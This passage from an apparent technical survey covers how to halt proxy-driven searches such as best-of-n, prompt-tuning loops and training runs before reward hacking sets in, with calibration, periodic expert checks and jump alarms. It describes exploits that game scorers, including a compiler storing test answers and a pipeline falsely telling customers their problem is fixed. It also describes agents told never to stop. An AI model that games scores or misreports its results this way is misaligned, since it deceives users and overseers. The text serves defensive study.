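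## Stopping with a few true measurements

Owners who do not want to rely on a detector, or on an assumed bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, can take some true measurements, such as expert reviews, long trials or scores from a much stronger judge. They can take these once, before the search, to choose a budget, or repeatedly during the search to see whether quality is still rising.

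### One calibration before the search

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present HedgeTune, a method that chooses the number of draws for best-of-n. It needs a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and treats true quality as a function r(u) of that percentile. It then finds the n that satisfies

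∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The winner of n draws has percentile u with probability density n uⁿ⁻¹. The left side of the equation is the rate at which the winner's expected true quality changes as n grows. The factor 1 + n log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. This boundary is the 90th percentile for 10 draws and the 99th for 100. More draws help as long as the average true quality, under this weighting, is higher above the boundary than below it.

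One of the paper's examples sets r(u) proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, so that quality is highest at the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the top. The equation then gives n = √(12 × 13), or about 12.5. Expected quality is 0.19 with one draw, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.32 with 80.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem has three conditions:

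- Increasing the search setting, such as n, must raise the probability of high-scoring outputs relative to lower-scoring ones.
- The proportional change in an output's probability, for a small increase in the setting, must rise continuously with its score.
- True quality must be bounded and non-negative.

Best-of-n meets the first two, and so does Best-of-Poisson, a variant from the same paper. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates, which lets the owner adjust the pressure smoothly.

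### More than one turn

These conditions are not enough. Suppose that, ranked by proxy score, the bottom half of candidates have a true quality of 0 and those from the 50th to the 99th percentile have a quality of 1. Above them are exploits with a quality of 0, except for the top 0.01%, which are real breakthroughs with a quality of 1. The winner's expected quality is

0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

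| Draws (n) | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 460 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 |

Quality peaks at 6 draws, falls until around 460 and then recovers, even though every condition of the theorem holds. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-n does have a single peak if true quality rises and then falls along the proxy ranking. But this may not hold for a mixed set of questions, because if quality peaks early on easy questions and late on hard ones, the average can have several peaks.

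Khalaf and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments. In some runs, true quality fell or stayed flat over small and medium numbers of draws and then rose suddenly. They call this "reward grokking" and leave explaining it to later work.

A method that only looks for a point of zero slope could therefore return the worst n instead of the best. An owner with paired scores can avoid this by calculating the whole curve. In a pool of K answers to one question, the answer ranked j from the bottom wins a best-of-n draw with probability C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each answer's true score by this probability and summing the results gives the expected quality for each n up to K. The curve shows every turn up to n = K but cannot rule out a later one.

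### What calibration gained in tests

Khalaf and colleagues first had a small language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, then reversed the proxy's ranking among the top-scoring ones. HedgeTune found where true quality peaked for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. They also tried soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With a calibrated λ, it raised expected true quality by 10% over ordinary best-of-n from about 50 draws onwards, even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of summaries.

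In the second experiment, the proxies' errors came from training instead of being built in. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard, and the researchers trained much smaller proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, with or without 25% label noise. Label noise and smaller datasets both made the decline in true quality more pronounced. With some proxies, true quality fell from the second draw, so it was best not to search at all. The researchers had gold scores for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in total, so this experiment does not show how well calibration works with only a few gold scores. In a later presentation, Khalaf and colleagues say the method requires a small set of paired scores and report that it also worked on two benchmarks of difficult exam questions, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

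Gui and colleagues tested calibration more strictly by choosing the cap on one set of answers and judging it on another. On one half of each task, they checked whether the four top-scoring answers out of 32 were worse on average than a random answer. If so, they chose the best cap on that half and measured its effect on the other. Six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model met this condition. In those six, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over always drawing 32. Over all 65, the average gain was 0.85 points.

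The spread of the top proxy scores, which needs no true labels, did worse than guessing at predicting where a cap would help. An ordinary measure of how often the reward model ranked right answers above wrong ones did about as well as the paper's own statistic, but that measure also requires true labels.

### Which outputs to measure

Measuring the true quality of a random candidate provides little information about a long search, because most random candidates would never win one. For estimating the quality of best-of-n, M true scores on random candidates provide about as much information as M × (2n − 1)/n² true scores on actual winners. So 1,000 random measurements are equivalent to about 190 measurements of winners for best-of-10 and 20 for best-of-100. An owner can avoid this loss by running best-of-100 many times and measuring only the winners, but each true measurement then requires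 100 proxy scores.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, which studies how to correct a judge before optimizing against it. In their simplified model, the starting system almost always gives a good answer but has a small chance ε of giving one of K bad answers, all of which the judge overrates. Each true label corrects the judge only on the labeled answer. With K = 100 and ε = 0.01, their theorem implies that about 7,100 labels on typical answers would still very probably leave enough errors for strong optimization to find. About 1,500 labels are enough if they go to answers that an optimized model might produce. If bad answers are ten times rarer, the 7,100 figure grows tenfold, while the 1,500 figure stays the same.

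Envelope sampling starts from the outputs of a model already optimized against the judge and gives extra weight to the less likely ones. On clinical notes and on a task about flattering the user, correcting the judge with these samples reduced reward hacking, which persisted when typical outputs were used instead. The equivalent for a pipeline search would be for the owner to run a small trial search and measure the true quality of its winners before choosing a budget for the real one.

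### When the calibration goes out of date

A calibrated n applies only to the candidate source, scorer and task mix it was calibrated on. In the earlier example with exploits, the best number of draws is about 70 when 0.1% of candidates are exploits, and gives an expected true quality of 1.43. If the share rises to 1%, the same 70 draws give −0.18, which is worse than picking at random.

The best n can also vary greatly between tasks. In the robot experiments of Khattar and colleagues, safe completion on one group of obstacle-avoidance tasks fell from 34% with 30 candidates to 14% with 50, then partly recovered with 75. On a task of handing over a can of soda, completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. These figures are rough, with only ten runs per task, and the researchers picked these cases because they showed a decline. Still, a cap of 30 would have suited the first group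 much better than the soda task.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends the idea behind HedgeTune, using a few questions with true scores to set the weights in a combination of models. For mathematics problems, calibration takes much less work because one reference answer per question can replace true scores for every sampled answer. Khattar and colleagues applied the same approach to the weights for safety and task progress in their robot's score. For two of their simulated errors, they fitted the weights on three tasks and tested them on the other 57. Safe completion rose slightly, from 52.3% to 53.9%, when the arm responded too strongly, but both safety and completion got worse when it responded too weakly.

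HedgeTune could suit a step inside a pipeline, such as one that drafts several replies and sends the one a judge prefers, as long as the drafting prompt and the judge stay the same. Once an outer pipeline search rewrites that prompt, the step produces different drafts, and the old percentiles no longer describe them. The owner would have to recalibrate after each accepted edit, or at least before deploying the result.

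### Checks during the search

Periodic measurement avoids this problem because it tests the current version. *EvalStop* proposes a rule for platforms that train many models on shared computers. The platform evaluates each model at regular intervals on a separate measure of quality, stops training when the result falls twice in a row, and returns the best saved version.

The paper tested the rule in a simulator that was programmed to produce the declines. The main experiment simulated 200 training jobs at a time, 80% of which used reinforcement learning against a reward model. In 60% of those, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the rest, it rose throughout, apart from random noise.

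| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt after two declines in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Halt every reinforcement learning run at a fixed point | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Halt when training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The false alarm rates seem to be shares of all healthy jobs, including other kinds of training that the fixed-point rule never halts. That rule must halt every healthy reinforcement learning run, while the two-decline rule would halt a little over 2% of them.

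These results show that the rule can detect a large, lasting fall when the evaluation measures the right thing, but not how often real training meets these conditions. The paper describes a test on real training records as the main missing step.

The rule became less accurate as the evaluation got noisier. If each evaluation is an average of yes-or-no judgments, with about half of them positive, its noise can be converted into a number of judgments:

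| Noise per check (standard deviation) | Judgments that give this noise | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 40 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

A hundred judgments do fairly well here because the simulated falls are large. The simulator also has no healthy runs that stay level, and the rule is weakest on those. If quality is constant and the noise is independent, any three successive results are in falling order one time in six. Over ten checks, the chance of seeing two declines in a row at least once is 77%. Halting on a plateau does not lower quality, but pipeline searches often go many rounds without progress before an edit helps, and this rule would often stop the search before that edit.

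Checking more often allowed earlier halts. The rule avoided 24% of the planned computation with a check after every 5% of training, 9.9% with a check every 15%, and 0.7% with one every 30%. Checks every 30% fall at 30%, 60% and 90% of training, which leaves little time for two declines after a peak in the second half. Requiring more declines in a row also reduced the number of halts, from 93 of the 200 jobs with two declines to 2 with four.

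Stopping late wastes computing but doesn't have to reduce quality, because the rule returns an earlier version. An owner who saves every leader can likewise go back to an earlier pipeline, and could run the search to the end and measure the leaders afterwards. Stopping early matters more when the search is expensive or when its candidates can do damage as they run.

### The price of a check

Small declines are expensive to detect. Suppose experts judge each output acceptable or not, and the owner wants to know if the acceptance rate has fallen from 50% to 47%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If each version answers different tasks, the number of judgments for each is about

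7.85 × (v₁ + v₂)/δ²

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of a single judgment for the two versions, δ is the difference to detect, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. A yes-or-no judgment has a variance of about 0.25 near an acceptance rate of 50%, so the result is 7.85 × 0.5/0.03², or about 4,360 judgments per version. At ten minutes each, that is over 700 hours of expert time for one version.

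Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this number, because a task that both pass or both fail contributes no noise to the comparison. If d is the share of tasks on which the verdict changes, the number of tasks needed is

7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²

| Tasks on which the verdict changes | Tasks needed to detect a 3-point fall |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4,350 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 5% | 430 |

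In the third row, 6.5% of tasks go from acceptable to unacceptable and 3.5% go the other way. The first row is what two unrelated versions would produce, so pairing them gains almost nothing. Versions that differ only by edits to a single prompt will often be much closer than that. The owner can also reuse the judgments on the old version and skip any task on which both versions give identical output. But a pipeline whose output is partly random may fail a task it passed an hour earlier, and reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so d stays above zero even when the pipeline has not changed.

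Each comparison at the 5% level has a 2.5% chance of falsely reporting a fall, so 20 independent comparisons would produce at least one false report about 40% of the time. Dividing the 5% among all 20 corrects for this but nearly doubles the number of tasks needed, from 860 to about 1,650 in the third row. Checking only when a new candidate takes the lead reduces the number of comparisons, since that may happen just four or five times in a search.

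A sudden collapse takes far fewer measurements to detect. In the *SpecBench* compiler search, the share of hidden tests passed fell from 43% to zero in one step. A compiler that really passed 43% of such tests would have about a 0.4% chance of failing ten in a row, assuming independent results, so ten hidden tests on the new leader would have been enough to reject it. Since true quality tends to drop suddenly in pipeline searches, a small check on each new leader may protect an owner better than a large one at the end, though neither is likely to catch a slow decline of a point or two.

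### Keeping the measurement out of the search

Using a trusted measurement to filter candidates, as well as to decide when to stop, turns it into a second scorer. If expert reviewers discard some new leaders and the search continues, candidates with flaws the reviewers don't notice accumulate. The same happens when a detector is used to filter candidates.

If the reviewers catch 90% of exploits and the search proposes 20 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 88%. If the owner instead halts the search at the first exploit the same reviewers catch, that chance falls to 10%, because one gets through only if they miss the first. Using new tasks every round would not stop the search from favouring whatever these reviewers tend to overlook.

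When the owner uses the trusted scores only to decide when to stop, the search proposes and ranks candidates exactly as it would without them. After 20 checks, the owner can return one of at most 20 versions. If the owner instead used each check to accept or reject a candidate, the search could follow about a million different paths. If every check reuses the same 1,000 trusted tasks, Russo and Zou's bound implies that the final trusted score overstates true performance on such tasks by at most 3.9 points on average in the first case and 8.3 in the second.

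This protection can easily be lost if the proposer can read the trusted scores or the reviewers' comments, because it can then adapt to them. The same happens more slowly when an owner stops a search, adjusts it based on the trusted result, and restarts it, because the owner's changes adapt the search to that result. An owner who expects to restart can set aside some trusted tasks for each attempt and keep a final set to use once, much as Gui and colleagues chose each cap on one half of their data and tested it on the other.

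Even a measurement kept out of the search will fail to detect any error it shares with the proxy. For example, reviewers who like confident prose as much as the judge model does would report steady improvement as the prose became more confident, even if true quality did not improve.

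## Halting rules inside the search loop

A measurement of true quality can stop a search only if the loop has a rule that uses it. Most loops instead stop at a preset limit. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), a guide to tuning the settings of learning algorithms, reports that people almost always chose a running time in advance, based on practical limits and intuition. Most pipeline searches also have fixed budgets.

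### What the search records and what ends it

An owner who may want to go back to an earlier version needs a record of every candidate. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a search system that keeps each program on its own version-control branch. A database holds each program's score, the program it came from, the changes made and ideas for further work.

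The agent that proposes changes should see less evaluation detail than the owner. In prompt tuning, Li and colleagues gave their optimizer agent only the overall validation score. When they also showed it the results on individual validation tasks, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 52% to about 50%. The drop is only about three answers out of 150, so it may be chance, but withholding those results has little downside and removes an obvious route to overfitting.

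Vesper halts after using 40 million tokens. Pythia, a prompt optimizer for clinical notes, halts when a prompt reaches its targets for finding real cases and rejecting false ones, or after seven rounds. For tuning training code, Li and colleagues instruct their agent never to stop, a rule that also appears in Karpathy's autoresearch. After several evaluations without progress, their agent receives a warning about stagnation, but the loop continues until its time runs out.

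An agent with such instructions will not halt itself, so a program or person outside the loop must halt it. The agent should not be able to override a halt, because to an agent that judges by the score, an exploit looks like the best result so far. The owner can override a halt, preferably after checking true quality and with a written reason. Many tuning programs can resume after a halt, as *Hyperparameter Optimization* points out, so a mistaken halt often only delays the search.

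### When the remaining gain is smaller than the error

Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, base the halt on measurement error. They designed their rule for Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose what to try next. The model gives a plausible range of scores for every setting, including those the search has not tried. After each round, the rule does three things:

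1. It finds the highest score that any setting could plausibly have.
2. It subtracts the score that the best setting tried so far almost certainly reaches. The difference is the most that further search could plausibly gain.
3. It halts the search if that difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the measured score.

A short proof justifies the halting rule. If no setting's score is wrong by more than ε, and further searching can raise the score by at most r, then the chosen setting's true quality is at most 2ε + r below the best available. Once r is smaller than ε, most of the possible shortfall comes from measurement error, which more searching cannot remove.

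Suppose a pipeline succeeds on 70% of 200 tasks. The standard error of that score is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.032

or 3.2 points. A one-point gain means two more successes, and a different sample of 200 tasks could easily add or remove that many. Comparing two versions on the same tasks helps, but if the verdict changes on 10% of them, the error of the difference is still about 2.2 points. One-point gains are therefore not evidence of improvement. Some may be real, and ten real ones would be worth having, but the search cannot tell which to keep. Cutting the standard error of the score to one point would take 2,100 tasks.

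Makarova and colleagues tested the rule on 19 small datasets, comparing each early halt with a full run of 200 rounds. The rule cut search time by 14% for one learning algorithm and 32% for another, and raised the final test error by an average of 0.3% to 0.4% in relative terms. Halting after ten rounds without improvement cut search time by 84% but raised test error by 3% to 5%. In some runs the early halt gave a lower test error than the full search, a sign of overfitting in the later rounds.

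The model can also be wrong about how much gain remains. In a second set of experiments, the researchers chose the tolerance themselves. At a tolerance of 0.01, the rule halted all 200 runs, and 41 of them had more than 0.01 left to gain. At 0.0001, it halted 112 runs, 12 of them too early.

Later papers refine the calculation. *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) proposes a rule that halts the search when the best setting found is, with high probability, within a chosen distance of the optimum. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proposes one that also weighs the cost of each further evaluation. Both rules still measure the distance to the best possible score.

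A pipeline search usually lacks the statistical model these rules need, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two rewrites of a prompt, as there is between two learning rates. An owner could instead halt when the best score has not improved by more than the error for some number of rounds, but this can end a search too soon. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, which tuned a program for spreading work across processors, the score stayed near 0.21 for more than 120 turns. Then the agent found that one restriction was blocking useful moves, and the score eventually rose to 0.23.

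None of these rules protects against a wrong metric. Makarova and colleagues estimate the error from how much the score varies between parts of the data. If a judge model overrates confident answers by 10 points, it does so in every part, so the variation stays the same and the rule does not detect the bias. With 20,000 tasks instead of 200, the threshold would fall to 0.32 points, and the search would run longer against the same flawed judge.

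### Halting to save computing

*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that halts individual training runs early to save computing, while the search continues with other runs. The system searches for a good schedule for training a language model. It trains for a while, changes settings such as the learning rate, and continues from a saved version. Every 15 minutes, a second language model compares plots of the current run with those of the best finished run and decides whether the current run can still outperform it. Across four tasks, the system ended 62.1% of runs early, which saved an estimated 40% to 60% of the computing.

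Under its instructions, the stopper's only goal is the highest validation score, and it must let a run continue when in doubt. Other signals, including KL divergence, may provide context but can never justify a stop on their own. If a run found an exploit, its validation score would rise steeply, so the stopper would keep it and cut runs without exploits that fell behind. That danger was small in Fang and colleagues' tests, where the validation score was the same kind of accuracy as the final test. The stopper was meant to save computing without losing accuracy, and it largely did. On a music theory benchmark, accuracy was 82.2% with the stopper and 82.8% without it, but the search without it was only 0.29 times as efficient.

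Stopping runs early can also introduce a new proxy. In *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines*, Chwa, Wu and Lu (2026) stop every trial early and use a trained predictor to estimate its final score. They acknowledge that early signals may be only weakly related to the final result. A search guided by the predictor will tend to favour settings that look better early than they turn out to be, so the most promising settings still need a full evaluation.

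### Steering the loop or choosing afterwards

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to correct a search that is getting worse. The researchers used Pythia to tune prompts that detect a symptom in doctors' notes, starting with only the symptom's name. They used 200 notes for development and held back another 200 for validation. They scored prompts by F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged notes that are correct.

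The first method was a guiding agent. Whenever a round brought no improvement, it told the search to abandon its current direction and try another. The second was a selector, which let all seven rounds finish and then picked the prompt with the highest development score. These are the F1 scores on the validation notes:

| Symptom (share of notes) | Round 1 | Round 7 | Guiding agent | Selector | Best round in hindsight |
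|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog (3%) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain (12%) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath (23%) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Pythia went back a step whenever the development score fell, but its results were still unstable. For brain fog, the share of real cases it found swung between 100% and zero. In the two rounds when it found none, accuracy was still 95% to 97% because almost all the notes were negative, so an owner who tracked accuracy would have had no reason to halt the search.

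With the guiding agent, the brain fog prompt scored 0.47 on the development notes and 0.00 on validation. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a post by the same research group, attributes the failure to overcorrection that made the swings larger. But Cagan and colleagues report in the paper that the swings on the development notes became smaller. The paper's other explanation, overfitting, fits better because every intervention was another chance to adapt to the same 200 notes.

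The selector picked round 1 for all three symptoms, so in these searches choosing among all past versions gave the same result as halting after the first round. The other six rounds contributed nothing to the final prompt. The brain fog figures are very rough because only about six of the 200 notes were positive, and one case changes the share of positive notes found by about 17 points. The 0.44 is probably too high, since the researchers identified that round by its score on the validation notes.

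### Which candidate to return

Returning the latest version is risky even when the search has recently done well. On shortness of breath, Pythia's prompt scored 0.76 in round 6 and 0.41 in round 7.

The best-scoring version is a better default, but its score is probably partly luck. While tuning prompts for HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, Li and colleagues' agent re-ran its best prompt on the 500 validation tasks, and the score dropped by 4.2 points. If the verdict changed on 20% of tasks between the two runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2 points, so a drop of that size is unusual but not extraordinary for a top-scoring prompt. The agent concluded that it needed consistent gains of 3 to 5 points before trusting a change. Re-running the best version takes one extra evaluation and helps detect a score inflated by randomness in the pipeline's outputs, but not one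 inflated by the choice of tasks.

When the score measures the right thing, picking the candidate with the highest score sacrifices little quality. Fang and colleagues returned the schedule with the highest validation score. On two of their four tasks, another run did better on the test set, but only by 1.6 and 0.8 points, which is within the noise for 500 test examples.

Li and colleagues' agent chooses the final prompt itself and may write a new one. On AIME, it submitted a prompt it had never validated, which scored 52.0% on the test set, compared with 49.3% for the best-validated prompt. The difference is four answers out of 150, which is weak support for letting the agent submit unvalidated prompts.

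An exploit will usually get the top score. Massachusetts General Hospital advises letting the search run and then picking the best outcome, but in the *SpecBench* compiler search, picking by visible score would have returned the table of stored answers. The owner would have to use true measurements to choose among the saved leaders instead.

### Pausing on a jump

Rules that wait for a trend are poorly suited to exploits. In the compiler search, true quality collapsed in one step and could not fall any further, so a rule that waits for two declines in a row, like the one in *EvalStop*, would never stop the search. A rule that halts when the proxy score levels off would eventually stop it, but would return the exploit if it chose the highest-scoring candidate.

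A jump alarm pauses the search when a new leader beats the previous one by much more than noise and earlier gains would explain. The simplest version is a cap on the score. Ishibashi and colleagues used Vesper to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, maximizing the sum of their radii. The best valid answer scored about 2.636, while some exploits scored over 10 billion. The researchers removed the exploits by discarding every score above 3. No valid answer can score that high, because the circles can't overlap and their total area is therefore at most 1, which limits the sum of the radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. A cap like this doesn't work for a success rate, which can legitimately reach 100%, so for most pipelines the alarm has to respond to the size of the change.

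Real improvements will sometimes trigger a jump alarm. Li and colleagues' agent raised an image classifier's accuracy from 65.75% to 79.86% by changing a single setting. The training schedule assumed 200 passes through the data, but the time limit allowed only 60 to 100. A jump alarm would have paused this search, and a reviewer who read the change could have cleared it quickly, whereas a permanent halt would have lost the 14-point gain.

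Reviewing every candidate would also catch exploits with small gains. In Vesper, a second agent can inspect each program after scoring. When a stronger model wrote the programs, this agent rejected 7.8% of them in one setup and 16.6% in another. When a weaker model wrote them, the agent found no exploits, and its reviews left less of the token budget for searching. In one setup with the weaker model, the best score was 2.627 with reviews and 2.636 without. Even with the stronger model, the runs without reviews did as well or better once the researchers had applied the cap. Each setup had only two runs, but the results suggest that when a simple check catches the exploits, reviewing every candidate may not be worth the tokens it uses.

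The alarm's main weakness is that it could miss a gradual exploit. A program that stored the answers to a few more tests each round could reach the top score without any large jump.

### An illustrative run

The following run is invented. It combines a budget, a jump alarm and occasional true checks. A company wants to improve a customer-service pipeline that a judge model scores on 200 test conversations. Before the search, the owner sets these rules:

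- The search may try 40 candidates.
- A candidate takes the lead if it beats the current leader by at least 3 points, and does so again on a re-run.
- If the leading score rises by more than 8 points at once, the search pauses. This is over three times the 2.2-point error of a comparison.
- Experts review 40 new conversations from the starting pipeline, from the leader after every 20 candidates, and from any leader that sets off the alarm. They judge whether the pipeline solved the customer's problem.
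- If the number solved is at least 10 lower than at the previous check, the search ends, and the owner returns the last leader that passed a check. Luck alone would cause a drop that large about 1% of the time.

Only the owner can lift a pause, and the agent that proposes changes never sees the experts' verdicts.

| Candidate | Judge's score | Problems solved, out of 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
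| Start | 70% | 26 | The search begins |
| 7 | 74% | No check | Takes the lead |
| 15 | 78% | 29 (after candidate 20) | Passes the check |
| 23 | 91% | 11 | Sets off the alarm and fails the check |

The experts find that candidate 23 tells customers their problem is fixed and closes the conversation, and the judge accepts this claim. The owner returns candidate 15. The three checks cover 120 conversations, which take 20 hours at ten minutes each.

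If the budget had been the only halting rule, the search would have used its last 17 attempts to build on candidate 23 and returned it or one of its descendants. With scheduled checks as well but no alarm, the experts would have found the problem after candidate 40. The owner could still have returned candidate 15, but those 17 attempts would have been wasted. If the jump had been a real improvement, the alarm would have taken nearly seven hours of expert time and caused a delay.

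These rules would probably miss a slow decline. Suppose each new leader gained 4 points from the judge by sounding more confident, while the share of problems it solved fell by 2 points. After five leaders, the judge's score would be 90%, and the true success rate would be 10 points lower than at the start. No jump would have set off the alarm, and the experts would expect only four fewer solved problems out of 40, about the size of the noise. For an 80% chance of detecting this loss before release, the owner would need to run the first and last pipelines on the same set of about 150 questions, assuming the verdict differs between them on 20% of the questions. Reviewing those answers would take about 50 hours.
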